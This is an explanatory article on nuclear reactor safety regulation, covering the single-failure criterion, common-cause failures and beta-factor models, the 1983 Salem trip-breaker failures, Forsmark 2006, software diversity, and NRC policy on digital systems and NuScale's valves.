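The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2005), in *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"*, credits the single failure criterion with generally robust designs, because designers have to study their systems' weaknesses to find the worst single failure. But the criterion sets no target for reliability, so two pairs of valves can both meet it even if one pair fails far more often. If the valves in a pair stick independently, both will be stuck 1.4% of the time when each is stuck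 12% of the time, but only once in a million demands when each is stuck 0.1% of the time.

The criterion can also direct attention to the wrong accidents. Suppose that a large pipe breaks once in 100,000 years and that an emergency pump fails once in 100 demands. The two will coincide once in 10 million years, and the applicant must design for it. Now suppose that outside power fails once in 30 years and that both emergency generators fail together once in 1,000 demands. The plant will lose all AC power once in 30,000 years, over 300 times as often. But if the generators fail independently, the criterion does not cover this accident, because it involves two failures. The NRC had to address total power loss in a separate rule. It also added requirements for reactors that fail to scram and, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, for the backup supply of water to steam generators.

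In 2003 the commissioners asked for alternatives, and the staff presented three in SECY-05-0138, *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion* (NRC, 2005). All three use probabilistic risk assessment, which models the plant to estimate how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident.

One alternative would use the model to choose which accidents an applicant must analyse. The applicant could exclude a sequence of events that was rare enough, even if it involved only one failure, but might have to include a more likely sequence with several failures. The applicant would also have to show that the combined frequency of all excluded sequences was low. Another alternative would keep the criterion but relax the demand for redundancy in systems that matter little to safety. The most ambitious would set a reliability target for each safety function,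 with more redundancy and diversity for more frequent events. The staff also compared these alternatives with the existing practice of changing requirements case by case.

The staff's own modeling supported considering a change. They varied the redundancy of different systems and calculated the effect on core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage the fuel. Removing duplicate equipment raised the frequency sharply in some systems and hardly at all in others, with effects that differed by two orders of magnitude. A uniform rule therefore makes some owners pay for equipment that adds little safety.

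The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed with the staff that it was too early to choose. One obstacle was enforcement, because nobody had defined what would count as violating a reliability target. An inspector can count two pumps, but checking that a system works 999 times in 1,000 takes years of records. The commissioners approved releasing the technical report for public comment. In a 2006 notice, the NRC included the work in its plans for new licensing rules, to be called Part 53. In 2007 the commissioners agreed to defer rewriting the reactor requirements.

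### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The NRC put Part 53 into effect on 29 April 2026 as an alternative set of rules for commercial nuclear plants. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that Part 53 is optional and that the older routes, Parts 50 and 52, remain open. *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications*, by the think tank American Action Forum, says that Part 53 departs from the single-failure criterion and lets developers use risk measures that suit their own designs.

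The single-failure criterion still applies under Part 50. The definition of a single failure was still in place on 26 August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations. In December 2025, the NRC proposed adopting a newer edition of the main American standard for nuclear safety systems in *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (NRC, 2025). That standard has its own single-failure requirement.

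A larger change may follow from *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the rewrite of the reactor licensing rules that the NRC (2026) proposed on 1 July 2026. It would let applicants depart from the general design criteria without requesting an exemption, and a new section would let them propose acceptance criteria based on risk or performance in place of existing prescriptive ones. Because the general design criteria impose the single-failure test on protection and cooling systems, an applicant could argue for a system that does not meet that test. The proposal would also set thresholds, based on data where feasible, for the events that a reactor's design must handle, which resembles the 2005 idea of letting risk estimates decide which accidents to analyse.

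Doane describes an existing industry method for advanced reactors that examines combinations of failures over a wide range of frequencies. In the staff's view, this makes a separate single-failure analysis unnecessary. The method can include two generators failing together, which the single-failure criterion may leave out, but the result then depends on an estimate of how often that happens. A risk assessment needs such an estimate for every set of duplicate equipment in the plant, whereas a reviewer can apply the single-failure criterion without one.

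### When the copies fail together

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause. The single-failure criterion covers some of these, because it counts several failures from one occurrence as one. The NRC's *Interpretation of Single Failure Criterion for a Systems Interaction Analysis* states that, in a system with two redundant components, any failure that disables both violates the criterion, while a failure of one only reduces the redundancy. An analyst who traces the wiring far enough should therefore find a fuse that feeds both channels.

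The single failure criterion works less well when the cause of a failure is not a component. An analyst can use the drawings to consider each pump, valve and fuse failing in turn, but the drawings do not show a designer's mistaken assumption or a technician's bad habit. *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to the Advanced CANDU Reactor (ACR)* (Nie, Stretch and colleagues, 2006) describes the criterion as a measure against random failures.

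The reactor cases already described show most of the usual causes:

- **Requirements:** The designers of the scram system had not allowed for a slow loss of air pressure, which exposed every rod.
- **Design and manufacture:** HFA relays shared coil spools that could crack or melt.
- **Installation and maintenance:** Installers at one plant badly coupled the level sensors of all four channels.
- **Environment:** Seawater at Fukushima reached equipment for both the AC and DC supplies.
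- **Power and other supplies:** Both of Fukushima's condensers needed electricity to reopen their valves.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards adds several human errors in succession and damage to equipment that stands close together. It also points out that two components may fail independently at the same time. The problem also occurs outside reactors. *Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices* (Wood, Muhlheim and colleagues, 2013) includes cases involving a rocket, a telephone network and a computer chip.

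Browns Ferry shows how badly a calculation can go wrong if it assumes that failures are independent. In 1980, 76 of its 185 control rods stuck during a routine shutdown. If each rod had independently had a 1% chance of sticking, the chance of 76 or more sticking at once would have been less than one in 10⁹⁸.

Reliability analysis is built on the assumption that failures are random and independent, which Rubel, in a draft paper on dependent failures, calls "a simplistic view of real-world failures". Rubel also defends the approach because it has helped engineers build very complex systems, partly by encouraging them to keep redundant parts physically separate. The assumption does less harm if designers treat independence as something they have to achieve.

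### What is a second copy worth?

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for shared failures. Let *p* be the probability that a channel won't work when needed, and let β be the share of a channel's failures that also disable its partner. Shared causes then contribute β*p* to a channel's failure probability, and causes that affect only that channel contribute (1 − β)*p*.

Now take two channels with one-out-of-two voting. The pair misses a real demand if a shared cause disables both, which has probability β*p*. It also misses the demand if each channel fails for its own reasons, which has probability (1 − β)*p* multiplied by itself. Adding the two gives, to a close approximation:

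P(miss) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If *p* is 1% and β is 5%, the shared part is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000, and the separate part is 0.0095 squared, or 0.9 in 10,000. The pair misses about 5.9 demands in 10,000, compared with 1 if the channels were fully independent. The second channel is still well worth having, because a single channel would miss 100.

A third identical channel helps much less. The chance that all the channels fail separately becomes a cube instead of a square, which makes it almost zero. But the model assumes that a shared cause disables all three, so the system still misses 5.0 demands in 10,000, and a fourth or tenth channel would not noticeably reduce that.

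The extra channels also cause more spurious trips. The table assumes that each channel has a 1% chance of a false signal in a given period, and that 5% of false signals come from causes that affect every channel. The figures are per 10,000 demands or periods.

| Channels that must call for a trip | Missed demands if channels are independent | Missed demands with β = 5% | Spurious trips with β = 5% |
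|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One of two | 1 | 5.9 | 194 |
| One of three | 0.01 | 5.0 | 287 |
| Two of three | 3.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

Adding a third channel to a pair, with one-out-of-three voting, prevents about one missed demand in 10,000 but adds 93 spurious trips per 10,000 periods. If restarting the plant carries even a small risk, it may do more harm than good. The third channel is more useful with two-out-of-three voting, which misses slightly more demands than the pair but cuts spurious trips from 194 to fewer than 8 per 10,000 periods. Independent channels would cut them to 3, so shared causes limit this benefit too.

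The formula also shows that reducing β or *p* would help more than adding identical channels. If the designers could reduce β from 5% to 1%, two channels would miss only 2.0 demands in 10,000, which no number of identical channels could achieve at the original β. Halving *p*, perhaps by testing twice as often, would reduce the misses to 2.7 with β still at 5%. More frequent testing would achieve this only if the tests could reveal shared faults, and a test that repeats the designers' mistaken assumption will not reveal them.

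Shared failures matter relatively more when the components are more reliable. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and β stays at 5%. Independent channels would both fail once in a million demands, but the model predicts that the pair will fail 51 times in a million. The better channels make the pair safer, but assuming independence now understates its failure rate by a factor of 51, compared with 6 before. However reliable the channels are, redundancy can never improve on a single channel by more than a factor of 1/β, which is 20 here.

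### How well can anyone know beta?

In principle, engineers can measure β by counting the shared failures in maintenance records, but shared failures are rare, so the estimate is imprecise. If a company finds 100 failures of one type of valve and judges that 5 were shared, the best estimate of β is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. For two channels with a *p* of 1%, that range corresponds to between 2.6 and 12 missed demands in 10,000. Even a record of 50 failures with none shared would be compatible with a β of almost 6%.

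Those intervals are too narrow if they were calculated as if each failure were independent. Shared failures come in clusters, and one badly trained technician might have caused all five. The count also depends on judgement. If two sensors drift out of range a month apart, engineers may disagree about whether to record a shared calibration error or two unrelated faults.

Testing the complete system avoids these judgements but takes too long. To show with 95% confidence that a pair misses no more than 5.9 demands in 10,000, the owner would need about 5,100 tests without a failure. At one test a month, that would take more than 400 years.

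Analysts can pool records from many plants instead. Guidance from the NRC cites a common-cause failure database with its own methods for collecting and classifying events. Pooling gives analysts more failures to study, but these may come from older equipment and from sites with different maintenance. Owners also tend to fix the cause of a shared failure, so an old record may overstate the risk from that cause, and analysts can't use it to identify the next cause.

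Reliability data are even harder to transfer to a new design. In 1993 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards doubted that there was enough data to assign reliability values to the new passive safety systems. Taylor replied that the staff shared the concern and had started research on it. The new systems used the same kinds of valves as older plants but at much lower pressures, so the old failure rates might not have applied.

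Where data are lacking, β can be estimated with the scoring scheme in IEC 61508. The scheme gives points for defences such as separate cable routes, different technologies and staggered maintenance, then converts the total into a β between 0.5% and 5% for logic solvers, or between 1% and 10% for sensors and final elements. The scores help engineers see what they can improve, but the β values are structured judgements rather than measurements of the plant.

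Uncertainty about β matters less for deciding which failures to work on first than for proving how reliable a pair is. With a *p* of 1%, shared failures outnumber separate ones once β exceeds about 1%. An engineer who knows only that β is between 2% and 10% can therefore tell that most of the danger to a pair comes from shared causes, and can work on those first. But that range does not support telling a regulator that the pair will miss fewer than 5 demands in 10,000. A licensing system based on estimated risk needs numerical claims like this more often than one based on counting failures.

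Another objection is that the model is too crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel, but at Browns Ferry most of the rods went in. Multi-parameter models, such as the multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models, have separate parameters for causes that disable two channels, three channels and so on.

The difference can be large. If *p* stays at 1% and the chance of a shared failure in any given pair stays at 5 in 10,000, but only half of these failures also disable a third channel, one-out-of-three voting misses about 2.6 demands in 10,000. That is roughly half the 5.0 predicted by the beta-factor model, which therefore understates the benefit of the third channel. But two-out-of-three voting misses nearly 13, compared with 7.7 in the beta-factor model, because there are three pairs of channels and losing any one pair defeats it. IEC 61508 adjusts β in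 the same directions, halving it for one-out-of-three voting and raising it by half for two-out-of-three.

These models describe partial failures better, but they need more data. An analyst with five shared failures to estimate one parameter must now divide them among several. Analysts still use the beta factor partly because the records often cannot support a more detailed model.

Software is the hardest case because two channels that run the same program on the same input will normally compute the same answer. For a fault triggered by that input, β is close to 100%, so the formula reduces to roughly *p* and the second channel adds almost no protection. In practice, each channel usually has its own sensors, and the slight differences between their inputs may be enough for one channel to avoid triggering the fault. There is no agreed figure for how often that happens.

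Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Analysis of Various Design Architectures for High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, adapt the scoring approach to software. They model a four-division reactor trip system, first with the same program in every division and then with one program in two divisions and a different one in the other two. They calculate β by scoring the similarity of the inputs, the testing, the developers' safety culture and several other factors. They present the results, which are based on limited design information and test data, as a demonstration of the method, not an evaluation of a real system.

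A cautious designer can set β to 100% for software instead of estimating it. All copies of a program then count as one component, so the single-failure test applies to the shared program instead of to each box that runs it. The designer has to show that the plant remains safe if all the copies fail together.

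## What makes a backup shutdown path independent?

If all copies of a program count as one component, the plant needs another way to shut down when that component fails. The backup is useful only if the fault that disables the copies leaves the backup working. Copies of a mechanical part need the same kind of backup, as operators at the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey discovered in February 1983.

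### Two breakers with the same worn part

At Salem, electric latches held the control rods above the core. Power for the latches passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods. Each breaker had strong springs pushing it open and a catch holding it shut. Lifting a small trip bar released the catch.

The protection system used an undervoltage device to lift the bar. While the reactor ran, an energized electromagnet in the device held back a spring. When the protection system cut the current, the spring was supposed to move a lever and lift the bar. The design was therefore de-energize-to-trip, and it was also redundant because each breaker had its own set of logic circuits.

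On 25 February, during a start-up of Unit 1, the water level in a steam generator fell to the trip limit. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened because both undervoltage devices had stuck. NRC's *Salem Restart Evaluation* (1983) attributes this mainly to wear, accelerated by poor maintenance and a lack of lubrication. Investigators could not reproduce the failure because someone had lubricated the devices soon after the event.

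The two devices shared a design and a maintenance history. Apparently nobody had lubricated them between their manufacture in about 1972 and January 1983, when technicians used a lubricant that the manufacturer, Westinghouse, did not recommend. Westinghouse had advised owners in 1974 to clean and lightly lubricate devices of this type, after one stuck during a test at the H. B. Robinson plant. Its original manual had warned against relubricating them, according to a letter reproduced in NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983).

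There had been warnings at Salem's Unit 2, where one breaker failed to open in a test in August 1982 and one failed during a real trip in January 1983, though the other breaker opened. Four other plants had also reported single failures. A second breaker is meant to cover such failures, but each one was also evidence that the second breaker might have the same problem. After the January failure, technicians serviced the devices on Unit 1, and both breakers there worked on 20 February but failed two days later.

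The owner's tests were also poorly suited to finding the fault. Staff tested each undervoltage device about every two months. They opened the breakers every week, but with a different coil, so the weekly tests could not reveal a sticking undervoltage device and probably added to the wear.

### How the operators shut the reactor down

The other coil, called the shunt coil, was an energize-to-trip device that lifted the same trip bar. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage devices. The manual switch in the control room cut the current to those devices and also energized the shunt coils.

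On 25 February the operators used the switch 20 to 30 seconds after the automatic signal. The shunt coils opened the breakers and the rods fell. The operators had seen alarms, checked the instruments and decided to shut down the reactor, and they did not realise for about half an hour that the automatic trip had failed.

The same failure had occurred on 22 February, but nobody noticed it. Part of the plant's electrical supply failed and disabled the feedwater control, and the operators decided to trip the reactor at almost the same moment as the automatic signal arrived. One of them pulled the handle off the switch and had to refit it. The manual trip still came so promptly that it hid the failure of the automatic one, and the company restarted the reactor with both breakers defective. It discovered the failure only on 26 February, when questions from the NRC led it to re-examine a computer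 printout of the sequence.

The operators did have some time to act. In the worst case the NRC staff reviewed, reactor pressure stays within design limits if the turbine is stopped within about a minute and a half of losing feedwater, even with the rods still out.

### Why the backup needed power

In *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (July 1983), the NRC asked owners of pressurized water reactors with trip breakers to make the shunt coil act automatically. In the Westinghouse version, the protection system's output also keeps a relay energized. When the output stops, the relay drops out and connects a battery supply to the shunt coil.

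If a breaker had room for only one of these devices, the undervoltage device would usually be the better choice, because it also acts when a wire breaks or a battery dies. But this property depends on a constant current, and a coil energized for months must not overheat, which limits the force designers can build into the device. A shunt coil carries current only for a moment, so it can pull harder, and its mechanism is simpler.

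The two devices therefore have different weaknesses:

| What goes wrong | Undervoltage device | Shunt coil |
|---|---|---|
| The device loses power or its wire breaks | Opens the breaker | Cannot act |
| The undervoltage device's latch sticks | Cannot act | Opens the breaker |
| The trip bar or the breaker itself jams | Cannot open it | Cannot open it |
| The protection logic never calls for a trip | Does not act | Does not act |

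A less reliable backup can be better than a second identical device if it shares fewer causes of failure with the first. Suppose an undervoltage device fails once in 100 demands and has a beta factor of 5%. Two of them on one breaker would both fail about 5.9 times in 10,000 demands. Replacing one with a shunt coil that fails three times in 100 demands, but shares no causes of failure with the remaining device, would reduce that to 3 in 10,000. The shunt coil would remain the better choice until its own failure rate reached about 5.9 in 100. A jammed trip bar would add the same risk to either arrangement.

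Later experience supports the change. NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992), a supplement to the 1983 letter, reviewed failure reports from 1986 to early 1991. It found several cases in which only one of the two devices had failed, and only one case in which both failed to open the breaker. Owners also improved their maintenance and testing during this period, so these results can't be attributed to the second coil alone.

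The undervoltage devices also continued to have shared faults. NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-09* (1993) describes another failure on this type of breaker, and Westinghouse warned every recorded customer who had bought parts from the affected batch. A bad batch could put the same defect in both of a reactor's breakers, but the shunt coils could still open them.

### How much separation does the American rule require?

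Even with two kinds of coil, the reactor depended on one kind of breaker. At a meeting recorded in NRC's *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983), J. Ebersole said that breakers were less suited to frequent switching than contactors, another type of heavy electrical switch. NRC staff replied that they would consider contactors for a separate scram system, and acknowledged that nobody had tested how long the breakers would last.

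In June 1984, the NRC adopted a wider rule, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, which is section 50.62 of the nuclear power regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations. An ATWS is a disturbance expected during a plant's life, such as a loss of feedwater, followed by a failure of the reactor trip system. The rule requires every pressurized water reactor to have separate equipment that stops the turbine and starts the auxiliary feedwater, which keeps removing heat. This equipment must be diverse from the reactor trip system and independent of it.

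Only reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second, diverse scram system. Westinghouse reactors such as Salem's do not need one. A regulator might accept this because, in the pressure analysis for Salem, stopping the turbine early enough keeps the pressure within limits even if the rods stay out.

The rule requires more of boiling-water reactors, including an alternate way of inserting the rods, with its own valves to release the air that holds the scram valves shut. This would help if the normal solenoid valves stuck, but it would not have helped at Browns Ferry in 1980, because the rods would still have needed empty discharge pipes. The rule also requires a system that pumps a boron solution into the reactor. Boron absorbs neutrons, so the solution can stop the chain reaction without moving any rods. Owners must also install equipment that lowers the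 power by automatically stopping the pumps that circulate water through the core.

The rule requires independence only "from sensor output" onwards. Two systems can therefore comply without being completely independent, because they can read the same sensors, and a fault in those sensors could give both the wrong input. Sharing sensors is a reasonable way to reduce equipment if the sensors are redundant and varied.

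The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the American nuclear industry, makes a different criticism in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*. It points out that the regulator raised the problem in the mid-1960s, and argues that other measures had already reduced the hazard by the time the rule arrived. The NRC took a more favourable view in 1992, counting the rule as a further reduction in risk on top of the better breakers.

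### Backup generators that needed the failed supply

A backup can use different machinery from the main system and still depend on it for a small service. Forsmark 1, a boiling-water reactor in Sweden, had four safety trains, each with its own diesel generator and uninterruptible power supply. Off-site power or the diesels could feed the pumps. The uninterruptible supplies fed instruments and controls that could not tolerate a brief interruption.

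In each of these supplies, a rectifier turned alternating current into direct current, which charged a battery. An inverter then turned direct current back into alternating current for the instruments. If the incoming power failed, the battery was supposed to feed the inverter without a break.

On 25 July 2006, work in the switchyard outside the plant caused a short circuit. The plant disconnected from the main grid, and its internal voltage dropped, then rose to about 120% of normal. In two of the four trains, the surge tripped both the rectifier and the inverter. The batteries were still charged, but with the inverters off, their power could not reach the instruments. The designers had prepared for a loss of incoming power but had given too little attention to overvoltage.

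All four diesel generators started. But a generator could connect to its train only after the control equipment received a signal that the engine had reached the right speed, and the equipment that produced this signal ran on the uninterruptible supply. In the two trains that had lost that supply, the diesels ran but did not connect, so those trains' pumps had no power either. Operators restored power to them by hand after about 22 minutes. The reactor had scrammed, and the other two trains were enough to cool it.

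It was mainly luck that only two trains failed. The other two had the same kind of power supply and were exposed to the same surge, and nothing in the plant's design would have kept it from disabling all four. An analyst who checked whether each diesel could survive a loss of grid power would have approved the design. To find the dependence, the analyst would have had to trace the speed signal back to its own power source.

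Earlier replacement work did contribute. In 2005 the plant had installed new relays to disconnect the main generators if their frequency fell too low. Unlike the old relays, these worked only if their three phases were wired in the right order. Somebody wired them in the wrong order, so they did not act when the turbines slowed down, and this delayed the switch to another source of power. Replacement less clearly explains the failure of the uninterruptible supplies. The rectifier did not reliably trip early enough to protect the inverter, and an original installation could have had the same flaw.

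### Software faults do not spread out in time

At Salem, the shared fault gave warnings because it did not affect every device on the same day. Mechanical parts with a shared fault often fail at different times. Suppose a flaw will make each of two relays stick at some point in the next ten years, and technicians test both every month. If the dates on which they stick are unrelated, both relays will stick in the same month only about once in 120 cases. Usually the technicians will find one stuck relay and have time to inspect the other.

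Parts with the same flaw fail at different times because of differences in manufacture, surroundings and use. Wyman and Johnson argue that this spread in time has often protected plants but has also led engineers to mistake shared failures for random ones. Copies of a program do not have these differences, so they tend to reach a faulty instruction at the same time.

*Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2009) sets out two conditions for a common-cause failure in digital instrumentation and control (I&C) systems. Several components must contain the same hidden fault, and some event must trigger it in all of them before anyone can repair the damage. The event may be an unusual input, a particular time or a hardware problem. Years of normal running are therefore weak evidence that the fault is absent, because the trigger may never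 have occurred.

The load sequencer at the Turkey Point plant in Florida had a fault of this kind. When a plant switches to its diesel generators, a sequencer connects the pumps and other equipment in steps to avoid overloading the generators. Turkey Point's sequencer used several programmable controllers that regularly tested themselves. If a real demand arrived during a test, the controller was supposed to abandon the test and return to normal operation, but a programming error could prevent this. When a demand came, all the controllers were in self-test and none responded.

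The demand was part of a test, so nobody was harmed. But the self-test, which was meant to reveal hidden faults, had created one that could disable every controller at once.

Different software does not make a backup computer independent if it shares something else with the main computers. The Space Shuttle had four main computers and a backup with a different design and different software, but all five used the same clock. Minutes before one scheduled launch, a clock synchronization problem made the four main computers appear to fail, and the launch team called off the attempt.

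### Do independently written programs fail independently?

One remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams write the program separately and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. This would work very well if the programs failed independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

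Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and wrote 27 versions, each of which had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million inputs and compared their answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

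Six of the versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

Voting would still have been worthwhile. The published counts imply that three versions chosen at random, voting by majority, would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, 19 times fewer than the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have reduced failures more than 600 times. A designer who multiplied the failure rates together would therefore have expected far too much improvement.

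Some shared failures came from programmers making the same mistake. Others came from different mistakes that happened to matter on the same inputs. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already shown mathematically, in 1985, why this should be expected. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. If the programmers work separately, then averaging over all inputs gives:

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

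P(two versions both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right of the second line is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs, and it can't be negative. Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and never cause failures, while 7% of versions fail on each of the rest. An average version then fails on 700 inputs in a million. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on about 0.5 inputs in a million, but they actually do so on 49. The hard inputs alone make joint failures 100 times as common, even though no programmer has copied another.

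Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Two versions would then fail together less often than if they failed independently. The two coils at Salem have this property for a loss of power, which disables the shunt coil but triggers the undervoltage device. This property is much harder to arrange in software, because nobody has a list of the inputs that will be hard for each method.

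Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had developed N-version programming, objected that the experiment had not followed their full development method and that stricter acceptance testing would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether separately written versions fail independently, and had never claimed that the method could not improve reliability. The objection gives some reason not to apply the 19-fold figure to professional software, but assuming that versions fail independently would still require separate evidence.

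All 27 versions also started from a specification that Knight and Leveson intended to be correct. A wrong specification is a worse problem, because every team will try to implement the same mistake. Wyman and Johnson call this link between versions "fatal" and cite evidence that errors in requirements cause much more trouble than errors in coding. Turkey Point's fault was in the code, so a second team might well have avoided it. But if the specification for a program controlling the Browns Ferry scram valves had left out a slow loss of air, a second team working from it would probably have left it out too.

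### What American regulators require of digital systems

The NRC approved a four-point position on shared failures in digital systems in 1993. It does not rely on several teams writing the same program. The applicant has to assume that the digital system fails in all its copies and then show that the plant can cope. The four points are:

1. The applicant must assess the defence in depth and diversity of the proposed system, and show that it has dealt adequately with weaknesses to shared failures.
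2. The applicant must combine each assumed shared failure with each event in the plant's accident analysis, using realistic assumptions.
3. If the failure could disable a safety function, a diverse means must perform that function or a different one that achieves the same result. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to affect it.
4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls for critical safety functions, and these must be independent of the digital systems and diverse from them.

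The third point partly protects against a wrong specification, because the backup can do a different job. If one way of cooling the core fails, the plant may start another with its own requirements and machinery. The backup doesn't have to belong to the safety system if its quality is good enough. The commissioners also softened the fourth point. According to the NRC, they treated its more detailed instructions, such as which controls should be hardwired, as general guidance to apply case by case.

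The nuclear industry has long argued that this approach relies too heavily on diversity. EPRI's *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure* (2010), from the utilities' research institute, points out that a second system adds complexity and gives limited protection against errors in requirements. It recommends giving more credit to measures that prevent faults or their triggers, such as software that repeats the same simple cycle whatever the plant is doing. The utilities have an interest in this conclusion because they would pay for any second system, but the point about requirements agrees with Wyman and Johnson.

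The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed an alternative in *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital I&C* (2021). The applicant would first assume in the plant's risk model that the new digital system fails completely, and calculate how much the risk of core damage and of a large early release rises. The larger the increase, the more rigorous the protective measures would have to be, with diversity as one option among several. Engineers would then search for unsafe commands and their possible causes, and score the measures against them.

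This avoids guessing the software's beta factor when working out how much protection is needed. But somebody still has to judge whether the chosen measures provide that protection, and those scores are not failure rates. A diverse backup can work even if the engineers have overlooked the fault in the main system.

In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* (SECY-22-0076, August 2022), NRC staff asked the commissioners to allow approaches based on risk, which could include having no diverse automatic backup for a safety function. The commissioners agreed, with edits, in *SRM-SECY-22-0076*, released on 25 May 2023. According to NRC slides, they gave the staff a year to finish the guidance.

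The revised text in NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* still requires applicants to analyse each assumed shared failure, but they may now use realistic calculations, a risk-based approach or both. The depth of the assessment must match the system's importance to risk. The assessment now covers the whole facility with the digital system in it, including the equipment around the software, where Forsmark's hidden dependence lay. The 1993 wording referred only to the digital system.

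In its current review guidance, the ninth revision of Branch Technical Position 7-19 (May 2024), the NRC distinguishes shared failures that prevent a safety action from those that cause a spurious one. Reviewers assume that a failure to act coincides with normal operation, a disturbance or an accident. They treat a spurious action as an event that starts a problem by itself.

A fault of the second kind occurred at the South Texas plant before its reactor first started up. Software that averaged temperatures calculated 568°F for one channel when the true value was 530°F, so that channel called for a trip. Another channel was already in its tripped state for maintenance, which gave the protection system enough votes to trip the reactor. The error happened to be in the safe direction. Wyman and Johnson warn that a similar error could just as easily make a hot reactor look cool, and the channels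 would then not trip.

An applicant who leaves out a diverse automatic backup may have to rely more on control room operators. Salem's operators acted on what their instruments showed. A digital fault that also corrupted the displays would have made their judgement harder, which is why the 1993 position called for separate displays as well as separate controls.

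## What happened to one reactor's power-loss default when it was redesigned?

Some reactors depend less on operators and software because their emergency cooling starts when the electricity fails. NuScale Power, an American company, designed one called the US600, then redesigned it as the US460 and raised the heat output of each reactor module from 160 to 250 megawatts. In both designs, the emergency valves are set to open when power is lost. Opening them is safe only if the reactor does not lose its water too quickly, and if the water that flows back contains enough boron to prevent the chain reaction from restarting. NuScale had to change how it met both conditions in the US460.

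Each module has a reactor vessel inside a close-fitting steel containment vessel, which sits mostly underwater in a pool. NRC's *Engineered Safety Features*, part of the staff's safety evaluation of the US460, describes an emergency cooling system with no pumps and no extra water. Vent valves at the top of the reactor vessel release steam into the containment. The steam condenses on the containment wall, which passes the heat to the pool. The water then returns to the reactor through recirculation valves lower down. The US600 had three vent valves and two recirculation valves.

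### A valve to delay the default

In the US600, pressurized water in a small chamber held each of these five main valves shut. Emptying the chamber let the reactor's pressure push the main valve open. The water could escape only when two small valves, a block valve and a trip valve, were both open. DC power held the trip valve closed, so it was a de-energize-to-trip device.

At full reactor pressure, opening a main valve would have released coolant too fast. The block valve therefore had to close as soon as the trip valve opened. It was a spring-operated valve that responded to the pressure difference between the reactor vessel and the containment. A large difference closed it, and it reopened when the difference became small enough. Doane sets out the sequence:

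| Situation | Trip valve | Block valve | Main valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Energized and closed | Open | Closed |
| DC power fails at high pressure | Opens | Closes quickly and seals | Stays closed |
| Pressure falls below the threshold | Open | Reopens | Opens |
| DC power fails at high pressure and the block valve sticks | Opens | Stays open | Opens too early |

The position the trip valve took when it lost power was right for the later part of an accident, when the reactor needed circulation through the containment, but wrong for the beginning. The block valve counteracted it until the pressure had fallen.

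The block valves were needed more often in the accident analyses than they would have been in a real plant. In these analyses, an applicant may rely only on safety-related equipment, the class that has to meet the strictest nuclear requirements. The US600's DC supply was not in that class, so NuScale had to assume that it had failed, and as a result most of the accidents it analysed required the block valves to work.

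The most demanding case began with one main valve opening by mistake at high pressure. Because the analysis assumed no DC power, the trip valves on the other four main valves would also open, and their block valves would have to close in time to keep those main valves shut. If one block valve failed to close, a second main valve would open. The NRC staff calculated that this might push the fuel past its thermal limits, a sign of possible fuel failure, and raise the peak pressure in the containment.

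### Was closing an active function?

In its application, NuScale assumed that a main valve might fail to open, but not that a block valve might fail to close. The staff objected that the single-failure criterion applied to both. In December 2018, NuScale wrote to the commissioners, arguing that the closing of the block valve should count as passive or that the criterion should not apply to it.

The company pointed to simple check valves, whose failure the NRC had long treated as passive. It argued that an engineer could judge the block valve the same way, from its design and function, without reliability data. The staff replied that, unlike check valves, the block valve was the first of its kind, with no operating history and little testing. It also faced harsher conditions. Hot water containing boron might flash into steam as the valve acted, and the valve had to seal on the first try after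 standing in stagnant water.

The NRC's stricter 1994 policy applied to check valves with little pressure to move them. NuScale argued that its valve was different because the large pressure difference made it inherently reliable. The NRC staff agreed that the policy didn't apply directly to this kind of valve. But the valve's mechanism strongly resisted that pressure, so the staff would not assume that the remaining force was always enough.

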